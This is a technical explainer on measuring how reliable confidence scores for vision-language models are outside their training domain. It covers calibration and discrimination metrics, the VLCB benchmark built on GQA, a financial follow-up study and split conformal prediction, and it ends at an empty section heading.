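# Testing confidence estimators for vision-language models outside their training domain

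## Confidence scores and how they are judged

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, medical scans, charts and documents. A confidence estimator gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Many estimators learn from one collection of questions, often about everyday photographs, but users want to rely on them for other kinds of images too. Out-of-domain testing measures how reliable the scores are on those other images.

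Suppose an analyst gives a VLM a candlestick chart, which shows a share's opening, closing, highest and lowest price for each trading day, and asks when the price peaked and whether trading volume rose that day. The model names a date three days too early and reads the volume from the wrong day, but its answer is fluent and nothing in the wording signals a mistake.

This case is invented, but real models make similar errors. *FinMTM* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn questions about financial images, found that in low-scoring cases Google's Gemini 3 Pro often misidentified peaks, their dates or their values, then reasoned from those misreadings as if they were facts. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 candlestick questions, which they answered directly, without running code. The best of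 them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got 40.1% fully right. It scored 93.2% on simple visual questions, such as the direction of a candle, and 1.4% on questions that combine several events, intervals or panels. A model's fluent explanation is little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because the model may cite a volume pattern that had no causal effect on its prediction, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out.

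In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model with 80% accuracy whose answers all have the same confidence score. The model is wrong on twenty answers in every hundred, and a reviewer must recheck all hundred to find them. How much work a model saves therefore depends on whether something, such as a confidence score, distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

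### From an image to a score

Visual question answering is the task of answering a text question about an image. A dataset for this task contains images, questions and reference answers. A human or automated grader compares each model answer with the reference and marks it correct or incorrect. The share of correct answers is the model's base accuracy on that dataset.

In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. Each layer then computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in that sequence. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether the answer is correct. It learns from graded answers, while the VLM's weights stay fixed.

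Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, compare estimators from three families:

- Self-report methods need no training and use the model's own outputs. They may ask the model for a percentage, read the probability it gives to "correct", or average the probability of its answers over several rewordings of the question.
- Probes read hidden states as they stand, either just before the model begins its answer or after it has finished.
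- Perturbation methods push a hidden state in small steps and record how the model's predictions respond. The premise is that a state behind a correct answer resists the push better than one behind an error. A trained classifier turns the record into a score.

Probes and perturbation methods require access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give when they offer a model only through an online interface. Self-report methods can often work without this access.

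### Calibration, discrimination and their metrics

Confidence scores are judged on calibration and discrimination, and an estimator can have either without the other. An estimator is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Formally, for every score s that occurs, the probability that an answer with that score is correct equals s. Calibration depends on the data as well as the estimator. Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier that is well calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to remain so on others. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

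Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. The usual procedure sorts the answers into ten bins of equal width by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on) and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confⱼ − accⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of answers in bin j, n is the total number of answers, confⱼ is the mean confidence score in the bin, and accⱼ is the bin's accuracy. The best possible value is zero.

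AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing has 50%. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves it untouched.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score pₖ and the outcome oₖ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

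Brier = (1/n) Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

A lower score is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Papers often add AUCPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to how well the confidence scores identify correct answers. Random guessing gives an AUCPR of roughly the base accuracy rather than 50%. Many papers multiply all these metrics by 100, so an ECE of 7.1 in a table means 0.071.

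The example below shows how the metrics behave when three estimators score the same ten answers from a model, six of them right and four wrong.

| Answer | Outcome | Mixed score | Overconfident score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 | correct | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | incorrect | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 4 | correct | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 5 | correct | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
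| 6 | correct | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 7 | incorrect | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 8 | correct | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 9 | incorrect | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 10 | incorrect | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The mixed score has an ECE of 0.25, which is the sum of the contributions from its bins. The top bin holds three of the ten answers, each with a score of 0.95. Two of them are correct, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.667 = 0.283, and the bin contributes 0.3 × 0.283 = 0.085. The two answers at 0.85 are both correct and contribute 0.030. One of the two answers at 0.65 is correct, and that bin also contributes 0.030. The single answers at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15 contribute 0.055, 0.035 and 0.015.

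AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes 24 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and as half if the scores tie. Answers 9 and 10 score below all six correct answers, which adds 12. Answer 7 scores below four correct answers and ties with one, which adds 4.5. Answer 3 shares the top score with two correct answers, which adds 1. The AUROC is 17.5 out of 24, or 73%. For the Brier score, the squared differences add up to 1.945, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.1945. Answer 3, the confident mistake, contributes 0.9025 of that sum, or nearly half.

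| | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed score | 0.250 | 0.195 | 73% |
| Overconfident score | 0.356 | 0.339 | 100% |
| Constant score | 0 | 0.240 | 50% |

The overconfident score ranks the answers perfectly, because it gives every correct answer 0.98 and every incorrect one 0.92. All ten fall into the top bin, where the average score is 0.956 and the accuracy is 0.6. A reviewer who took the scores as probabilities and accepted everything above 0.9 would let four errors through. A cut-off at 0.95 would separate these answers without error, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues go too far when they argue in their financial study that a perfectly ranked but miscalibrated score yields no safe operating point. But finding the cut-off requires graded answers from the same domain, and an office that has just started using its model on a new kind of document may have none.

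The constant score has the opposite fault. It gives every answer the model's base accuracy p, here 0.6. All answers share one bin, the average score there equals the accuracy, and the ECE is exactly zero. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 50%. A share p of the answers has a squared difference of (1 − p)², and a share 1 − p has p², which makes the Brier score

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

or 0.24 in the example. By ECE the constant is the best of the three estimators, although it contains no information about any single answer. This is a known weakness of calibration measures. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as predictions accumulate. A forecaster who reports the true probability of each event scores at least 1/3. Part of the trouble is sampling noise in thinly filled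 bins. In the table above, the bin with the lone answer at 0.45 could never show a gap below 0.45, however good the estimator.

The natural reference for a Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy on the dataset. An estimator with a higher score does worse than someone who knows only that accuracy. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi et al.) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B answers 88.7% of questions correctly on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The model answers 37.2% correctly on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. The reference is therefore 0.100 on POPE and 0.234 on MMMU-Pro, so a Brier score of 0.15 would be worse than the reference on POPE but considerably better than it on MMMU-Pro.

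A decomposition shows where the reference comes from. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets it out in three terms:

Brier = calibration − resolution + p(1 − p)

The calibration term is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each bin. The resolution term is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall base accuracy, so it grows as the estimator sorts answers into groups whose accuracies differ more. For the mixed score, the terms are 0.0778 − 0.1233 + 0.2400 = 0.1945. Poor calibration adds 0.078 to the Brier score and sorting subtracts 0.123, so the estimator does better than the constant. The three terms are guaranteed to add up to the Brier score only if all answers in a bin have the same score. The ten bins used for ECE put 0.98 and 0.92 together, so the overconfident score needs a separate bin for each of these values.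 With that split, its resolution is 0.24, the largest possible, but its calibration term is larger, at 0.339.

*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses a bin-free version of the decomposition and compares the terms only within each dataset, because p(1 − p) differs between datasets. Common advice is to report AUROC and ECE side by side, but *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) instead recommends the Brier score or a similar measure together with its decomposition, which puts discrimination and calibration on one scale. The decomposition is useful here because an excellent estimator and a constant one can both have an ECE near zero, and the resolution term distinguishes them.

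### Accepting some answers and checking the rest

The reviewer's decision is a case of selective prediction, which means accepting every answer whose score clears a threshold and sending the others to a person. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the two standard quantities. Coverage is the share of answers that clear the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting the two against each other as the threshold falls from 1 to 0 gives the risk–coverage curve, which has six points for the mixed score.

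| Accept scores of at least | Coverage | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.45 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 40% |

Safe yield is the largest coverage at which the error rate stays within a set budget. With a budget of 25%, the reviewer can accept eight of the ten answers, with 20% only five, and with 10% none. Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate. The strictest threshold leaves three answers, and one of them is the confident mistake.

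Calibration matters when the reviewer has to choose a threshold without knowing which answers are correct. If scores are calibrated, the expected error rate among accepted answers is one minus their average score, so a cut-off at 0.8 keeps it at 20% or less. In the example, the five answers that pass this cut-off have an average score of 0.91, which implies an error rate of 9%, but the actual rate is 20%. A constant score, though perfectly calibrated, only lets the reviewer accept all ten answers or none.

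The area under the risk–coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number. If N answers are ranked from highest to lowest score, the area is the average of the error rates among the top one, the top two, and so on up to all N. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction in chemistry, notes that this area depends on the model's base error rate as well as the quality of the ranking. Even a perfect ranking cannot bring it to zero if the model makes mistakes. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the example of a classifier with a 29% error rate. Under the best possible ranking, the curve stays at zero error up to 71% coverage, then rises because only errors remain. The paper therefore subtracts the area under this ideal curve so that the remainder reflects the ranking. Without such a correction, a comparison across datasets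 partly measures differences in the model's error rate.

### Three kinds of shift

All of these quantities describe an estimator on a particular dataset. When the data change, the effect on the scores depends on what changed. In the definitions below, X is the estimator's input, such as a hidden state, and Y is whether the answer is correct.

Moreo defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs X while the probability of Y given X stays the same. Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.8 to both colour questions, of which the model gets 95% right, and counting questions, of which it gets 65% right. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated. On a dataset of mostly counting questions, answers with that score are right little more than 65% of the time, although the model has become no worse at either task. The standard remedy is to give more weight to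 training examples that resemble the new data. This works only if the training set contains such examples, and a collection of everyday photographs, for instance, contains few candlestick charts.

**A new base accuracy.** In prior probability shift, also known as label shift, the share of correct answers changes, while correct answers as a group look the same to the estimator as before, and so do incorrect ones. MMMU-Pro comes close to an example. Its four-option and ten-option versions draw on the same pool of questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 47.1% to 37.2% when the number of options rises. If only the base accuracy changes, from p to q, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

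new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 77.5% of questions correctly in the training portion of GQA, the set of questions about photographs that the VLCB benchmark uses to train its probes. If a confidence score is calibrated there, four in five answers that score 0.8 are correct. If the model's accuracy fell to 37.2% and nothing else changed, the same score should become about 0.41. If it stayed at 0.8, about three in five of those answers would be wrong, instead of the one in five that the score implies.

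The correction requires q, which a user in a new domain usually does not know. Moreo proves that, for two-class problems, calibrating scores, estimating class proportions and predicting accuracy on unlabelled data are equivalent, in that a perfect method for any one would yield perfect methods for the other two. Recalibrating scores without labels is therefore no easier than estimating the model's accuracy without labels.

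**The relation between hidden state and correctness can change**, meaning that the probability of Y given X differs between domains. Suppose a direction in the hidden state is strong for photographs in which the object in question is clearly visible, and the model usually answers correctly in those cases. On charts, which software draws with sharp edges throughout, the same direction might be strong for every image, including those the model misreads. A probe that relies on this direction would then give every chart a high score. *Shift Happens* (2021) classes this kind of change as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. Order-preserving rescaling of the scores cannot fix the problem either, because the ranking is wrong.

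The best evidence that this happens comes from text-only models. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, projected hidden states of the language model Llama-3.1-8B onto two dimensions chosen to predict answer quality on the training data. They then plotted the model's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Better and worse answers separated in part when the training data also came from TriviaQA. The separation weakened when the training data came from other datasets, and largely disappeared when it came from a different task. Simple linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on each dataset separately, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness, but in a form that a probe trained on other data could not use.

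A move from photographs to financial charts is likely to involve all three shifts at once, and they are hard to tell apart afterwards. If charts produce hidden states unlike any from photographs, the training data does not determine how those states relate to correctness. A probe's failure on charts could then equally be due to the new inputs or to a changed relation. AUROC offers a partial check. If only base accuracy changes, the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers each stay the same, and so does AUROC. If AUROC falls by more than sampling noise, something else has changed too, and correcting for the new base accuracy will not be enough.

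## How a benchmark that trains on one dataset and tests on others is built

A cross-dataset benchmark trains a confidence estimator on one dataset and tests it on questions from others. If researchers instead split one dataset at random, the test questions closely resemble the training questions, so the score is a poor guide to how well the estimator would work on charts or scans. Cross-dataset testing was used for text before it was used for images. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. To decide which answers to accept, they trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the passage length, the answer length, and the model's five highest answer probabilities.

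At 80% accuracy, coverage was 48% when the model's own top probability served as the confidence score. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD reached 54%, and one also trained on a second dataset, different from the test dataset, reached 56%. A perfect ranking would have reached 75%. These figures are averages over all 20 pairings of test dataset and extra training dataset.

In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) applied the design to images. They mixed VQA v2, which contains crowdsourced questions about everyday photographs, with AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make models trained on VQA v2 fail. Both datasets use the same pool of photographs, so only the questions were new. With 10% AdVQA questions in the mixture and an error limit of 1%, models could answer fewer than 5% of the questions when the probabilities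 they gave their own answers were used as the confidence estimate. The best trained estimator raised this coverage to 25%. Unlike in the text study, extra training data from other datasets did not help.

Related work detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (Shi and Lee, 2024) treats VQA v2 as the familiar dataset and five others as unfamiliar, including GQA, which VLCB uses as its training set. Whether a dataset counts as in-distribution therefore depends on what the estimator learned from. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough for selective prediction. As Kamath and colleagues point out, models often answer unfamiliar questions correctly, so rejecting all such questions would be too cautious.

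VLCB, the Vision-Language Model Confidence Estimation Benchmark, keeps its test datasets separate and includes material much further from everyday photographs. Kamath and Dancette trained the answering model on the source dataset, so the test material was new to both the model and the estimator. VLCB instead uses general-purpose VLMs as their developers released them and restricts only the probes' training data.

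### GQA as the only training source

Hudson and Manning (2019) used a program to generate the questions in *GQA*. They started from photographs with scene graphs, annotations that list the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. The program used these graphs to fill in 524 question patterns. For example, if a graph contained an apple on a white table, the program could ask for the colour of the apple on the white table. This produced 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs. Hudson and Manning then cut the set to 1.7 million questions to make common answers harder to guess. Even so, a model given no images answered 42.1% correctly, compared with 89.3% for people.

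Khanmohammadi and colleagues sampled 20,000 training questions and 5,000 validation questions from GQA, across about a hundred question types. They chose GQA because its answers are short and unambiguous, usually a single word.

Scores on the validation questions determine when training stops and which version of a probe to keep. The score is 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE), which gives somewhat more weight to ranking than to calibration. For two of the probes, a search over 50 configurations also uses this score to set the network size and learning rate. No medical or financial questions are used in these choices. Even a few dozen labelled charts could tilt the selection towards probes that happen to work on charts.

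The training loss gives correct and incorrect answers equal total weight, which complicates later comparisons of calibration. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 77.5% of the training questions correctly, so each correct answer counts only 0.29 times as much as an incorrect one. On its own, this loss would lower the score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right to about 0.54, as if the model were right half the time overall. The ECE part of the selection criterion pulls the scores back towards GQA's actual accuracy, but perhaps not all the way. On MME-Finance, the same model is right 51.7% of the time, close to the half that the weighting implies. Part of a probe's good calibration there could therefore come from the weighting rather than from what the probe learned about uncertainty.

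### Seven test sets at different distances

The test set has 30,514 questions from seven sources, counting the two versions of MMMU-Pro separately. The table gives one question from each dataset, some reworded for brevity.

| Test set | Questions | Sample question | Reference answer | Distance from GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, held out | 12,568 | Is the brown horse left or right of the person standing on the road? | left | Same source |
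| POPE | 9,000 | Is there a spoon in the image? | no | Near: similar photographs, simpler questions |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 60 | Is there any strawberry-flavoured yogurt in the fridge? | No, followed by a list of the yogurts there | Moderate: varied images, longer answers |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 and 10 options | 1,720 and 1,725 | What could have turned this potato leaf brown? | mite feeding | Far: college subjects, multiple choice |
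| MME-Finance | 892 | Which company does the chart show, and where do its shares trade? | Microsoft, NASDAQ | Far: charts and tables, figures to read |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4,549 | Which organ or tissue is marked on this MRI scan? | stomach | Far: medical images, multiple choice |

POPE is out-of-domain only in a narrow sense. Its photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that also supplied many of GQA's images. The questions are similar too. One sample GQA question in Hudson and Manning is whether there is any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple, and the POPE equivalent would be whether there is any milk in the picture. Half of POPE's correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". Some of the "no" questions name an object that usually appears with what the photograph shows, such as a spoon when the photograph shows a laid table without one.

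GQA and POPE make up 71% of the test questions, so an overall score mostly reflects everyday photographs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues defend this share as a way to keep results comparable with earlier work, which relies heavily on the two datasets. For example, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests confidence estimators on GQA, VQA v2 and POPE, all of which contain only everyday photographs.

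The medical questions cover fields such as radiology, pathology and dermatology. They come from GMAI-MMBench's validation portion because its publishers keep the answers to the much larger test portion secret. MMMU-Pro spans 30 college subjects, and some of its problems include up to seven images. MME-Finance contains candlestick charts, line charts, bar charts and tables, shown in screenshots or photographs of a screen. Its English release has 1,171 questions, but VLCB leaves out three categories that ask for open-ended explanations and have no single correct answer. The remaining 892 are easier to grade, and a good result on them does not show how well an estimator works when a model is asked to explain a trend.

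LLaVA-in-the-Wild is the only source of open-ended dialogue, and its 60 questions are too few to support firm conclusions. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 28 of them correctly (46.7%), and the sampling error on that accuracy is about 13 percentage points either way. An ECE computed with ten bins has an average of six answers per bin.

Most of these datasets differ from GQA in several ways at once. If a probe does badly on MRI scans, the cause could be the images, the medical vocabulary or the multiple-choice format, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The two versions of MMMU-Pro are an exception, because they differ from each other in little besides the number of wrong options.

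The held-out GQA questions are also an imperfect reference point. GQA's test portion has only 398 images, or about 32 questions per image. A model that misreads an image may get several of its questions wrong, so the 12,568 questions carry less information than the same number of independent questions would. The authors account for this by clustering questions in their significance tests. Base accuracy also differs between the training and test portions, by 6 to 11 percentage points depending on the VLM. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it falls from 77.5% to 69.0%. The data therefore shifts somewhat even when a probe is tested within GQA.

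### Checks for leakage

Questions that appear in both the training and test sets would make transfer look better than it is. Khanmohammadi and colleagues made 14 comparisons, checking the training and validation sets against each of the seven test sources. They matched examples on both the question text and a perceptual hash of the image, a short code that changes little or not at all when the image is resized or recompressed. They found no shared pair of image and question. When they compared images alone, they found five GQA training images in POPE, with different questions.

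These checks rule out copied questions, but test questions can still closely resemble the training questions, as they do in POPE, which makes it an easy transfer. The checks also don't cover the data developers used to train the VLMs. If that data included some of the test questions, a VLM's base accuracy on them would be higher than on new questions of the same kind, and its hidden states might reflect memorization of the question more than the content of the image.

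Other researchers can rebuild the benchmark, although some of the source licences do not allow it to be distributed whole. The public code repository, *BICR* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), provides scripts that assemble the questions from the original datasets and stop if any count differs from the published one. The models' answers and grades can be downloaded. The repository reproduces the published averages to within half a percentage point for trained methods and 1.5 points for self-report methods. The larger gap arises because the paper filtered the questions for each model and method, and the public code does not include that filter.

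### Five models and a limit of 64 tokens

The VLMs are DeepSeek-VL2, Gemma-3-27B, InternVL3.5-14B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B. All have public weights, which probes require. They range from 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters and have vision encoders from three lineages, so an estimator that works on all five is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one architecture.

Every model receives the same instruction to answer briefly and completely. Each model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers are repeatable, and it must stop after 64 tokens, or about 60 words at most. Software shrinks images whose longer side exceeds 2,048 pixels. Some of the medical images are more than 8,000 pixels high, so shrinking them may remove fine detail.

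The instruction to answer briefly produces very different answer lengths across models. On the GQA training questions, Qwen3-VL-8B writes 1.1 words on average and InternVL3.5-14B writes 29.6. On MMMU-Pro, DeepSeek-VL2 writes about 30 words and sometimes nothing. It gets only 18.4% of the four-option questions right, compared with about 25% for guessing, probably because some of its answers reach the length limit before naming an option. If so, some answers are labeled incorrect because they were cut off, not because the model misread the image, and an estimator could score better by predicting which answers will be cut off.

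| Base accuracy (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | InternVL3.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.7 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| GQA, held out | 69.0 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 52.3 | 35.3 | 60.0 | 48.9 | 36.7 |
| MME-Finance | 51.7 | 21.7 | 51.6 | 42.7 | 29.7 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 47.1 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 46.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
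| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| All test questions | 68.7 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 55.0 |

The models have similar accuracy on POPE but differ widely on the other test sets. LLaVA-NeXT-13B is about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-8B on everyday photographs but less than half as accurate on financial charts. A probe that kept giving scores typical of GQA would be overconfident on charts by around 50 percentage points for LLaVA-NeXT-13B and around 20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The same test set can therefore be a much larger shift for one model than for another.

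### How the judge assigns labels

Khanmohammadi and colleagues use gpt-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to grade each answer as correct or incorrect. It receives the image, the question, the reference answer and the VLM's answer, and outputs "yes" or "no". They use it even for multiple-choice questions, where a program could compare option letters. If those questions were graded differently, a difference between datasets might come from the grading rather than the estimators.

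To test the judge, one of the authors graded 350 answers without seeing its decisions. The sample had 50 answers from each test source, 25 that the judge had marked correct and 25 incorrect. Two answers could not be clearly marked either way. The author and the judge agreed on 342 of the other 348 (98.3%). Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.966.

All six disagreements were on MME-Finance, the ten-option MMMU-Pro and LLaVA-in-the-Wild. In the three on MME-Finance, the judge had rejected an answer that the author accepted. These three make up about 12% of the sampled financial answers that the judge marked wrong, but the sample had only about 25 such answers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. If it is near the upper end, the mislabelled answers would noticeably distort an estimator's measured calibration on charts, because a high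 score for a right answer that the judge marked wrong would count as overconfidence.

Agreement on the medical questions was perfect, but the author only had to check whether those answers matched the key. The audit does not test whether the key is medically correct.

### The financial follow-up

In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied the same design to finance alone. They kept the five VLMs, the 25,000 GQA questions, the 64-token limit and the judge, and replaced the test sets with three financial benchmarks. One benchmark exists in two languages, so there are four test conditions.

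| Condition | Questions | Content | Average base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinChart-Bench | 7,019 | Charts, with true/false, multiple-choice and open questions | 60.8% |
| MME-Finance, English | 1,171 or 892 | Charts and documents, with tasks from reading text to calculation | 44.8% |
| FinMME | 11,099 | Varied financial figures, with multiple-choice and numerical questions | 41.8% |
| MME-Finance, Chinese | 1,103 | The same kinds of task in Chinese | 34.5% |

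The study compares seven estimators. Three are self-report methods: Self-Probing (a stated percentage), P(True) (the probability of "correct") and Prompt Ensembles (the average answer probability over rewordings). The other four are trained on GQA. SAPLMA uses the final layer's hidden state after the answer, and InternalInspector uses the states of all layers. CCPS is a perturbation method. BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking) is a probe trained to give lower confidence when the image is blacked out.

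VLCB tested an eighth estimator, P(I Know), which uses the same kind of network and the same hidden state as BICR but is trained without blacked-out images. The financial study omits this estimator, so the study's results do not show how much of BICR's performance comes from those images. Both studies train each probe five times from different random starting points. VLCB averages the five resulting metrics, whereas the financial study averages the five confidence scores for each answer and then computes the metric once. Averaged scores are usually somewhat better than those of a single probe, so the numbers from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

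It is unclear how many English MME-Finance questions the financial study used. Its text describes the same 892-question subset as in VLCB, but its results table lists 1,171 questions. The larger number seems more likely because the base accuracies differ between the two studies. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 57.9% in the financial study and 51.7% in VLCB, and LLaVA-NeXT-13B scores 28.3% and 21.7%, respectively. Both studies used the same models, limits and judge, so the same 892 questions should have given nearly the same accuracy. The financial study's results therefore probably include the open-ended explanation questions that VLCB left out.

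This affects the comparison between languages, which is presented as a controlled contrast with the same tasks in both. If the English side had only 892 questions, it would lack whole categories that the Chinese side may contain, so a difference between the two could reflect the mix of tasks. If it had 1,171, the mix would be closer, but at least 68 English questions would still have no Chinese counterpart.

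To check the judge on financial answers, a single author again graded 100 of them, with extra weight on exact numbers and text in images. Agreement between the judge and the author was 94.8%, lower than in VLCB, and Cohen's kappa was 0.89.

### Limits of the design

Both studies train on GQA alone, so they measure transfer from only one source. Kamath and colleagues rotated their extra training dataset, but no one has trained these probes on, say, medical images and tested them on photographs under the same protocol. A probe may fail on charts because its method is poor or because its training questions were too simple and uniform. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in the financial study that their results are not the best achievable, and they leave training on financial data to later work.

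VLCB is entirely in English, and the follow-up adds Chinese only for one financial benchmark. Nearly all the tasks are single questions with short answers, unlike a long conversation about a document.

Neither study includes a closed model or one near the current frontier. Probes can't run on closed models, but self-report methods can, and a more capable model may judge its own answers better than an 8-billion-parameter one. *ConfBench for Vision-Language Models on Document Extraction*, also from August 2026, partly fills this gap by comparing stated confidence with token probabilities in four proprietary and three open-weight VLMs that extract information from documents. It degrades document images in 20 controlled ways to produce 1,346 variants, because clean documents produce too few errors to measure calibration at low accuracy.

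## The case for calibrating and testing on the deployment domain itself

Khanmohammadi and colleagues built VLCB around transfer because, as they rightly note, an estimator that works only on data like its training data "offers no deployment guarantee". Success on six unfamiliar datasets doesn't provide that guarantee either. For example, good results on medical scans and exam questions don't bound the estimator's error rate on a particular bank's charts. Bounding it requires graded answers about charts like the ones the bank will process, and anyone who has those can use them to calibrate and test the estimator directly.

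A careful deployer needs these grades anyway. A bank can't know whether a VLM is accurate enough on its reports until someone grades a sample of the model's answers. The bank can then use part of the sample to calibrate the confidence scores and the rest to test them, though the number of answers it needs depends on its error budget. On this view, few careful deployers need to know how an estimator performs zero-shot, meaning in a domain from which it has seen no labels. VLCB and its financial follow-up test estimators zero-shot, but many users could grade some answers from their own domain.

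The formal condition behind this argument is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of a sequence of examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but a run of GQA photographs followed by a candlestick chart is not, because the chart always comes last.

### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The split version leaves the model as it is and uses a separate calibration set of n graded questions. For multiple-choice questions it has three steps:

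1. Give each calibration question a nonconformity score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model considered the correct option unlikely.
2. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold t is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, t is infinite.
3. For a new question, compute one minus the probability of every option and keep the options that score t or less. These form the prediction set.

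Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90, and the error rate is 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so t is the eighth score, 0.62. On a new question, the model gives its four options probabilities of 0.48, 0.39, 0.11 and 0.02, which become scores of 0.52, 0.61, 0.89 and 0.98. The prediction set contains the first two options, whose scores are below t.

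The coverage guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof needs little more than counting. Add the score of the new question's correct option to the nine calibration scores. If all ten are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it is among the eight smallest with a probability of 8/10. In that case it is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration score, and the correct option enters the set. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the general argument and an upper limit. If no scores tie, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof assumes nothing about how good the model is. A poor model simply produces larger sets.

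Even within the right domain, the guarantee is only an average over all questions, so a bank could have 97% coverage on tables and 70% on candlestick charts and still meet an overall target of 90%. It also applies to sets of answers, whereas a reviewer usually wants to know the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have sets containing every option, and the other 40 have sets containing a single option, which is wrong for ten of them. Coverage is 90%, but a reviewer who accepts the single-option answers will be wrong on a quarter of them.

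### What in-domain calibration achieves for VLMs

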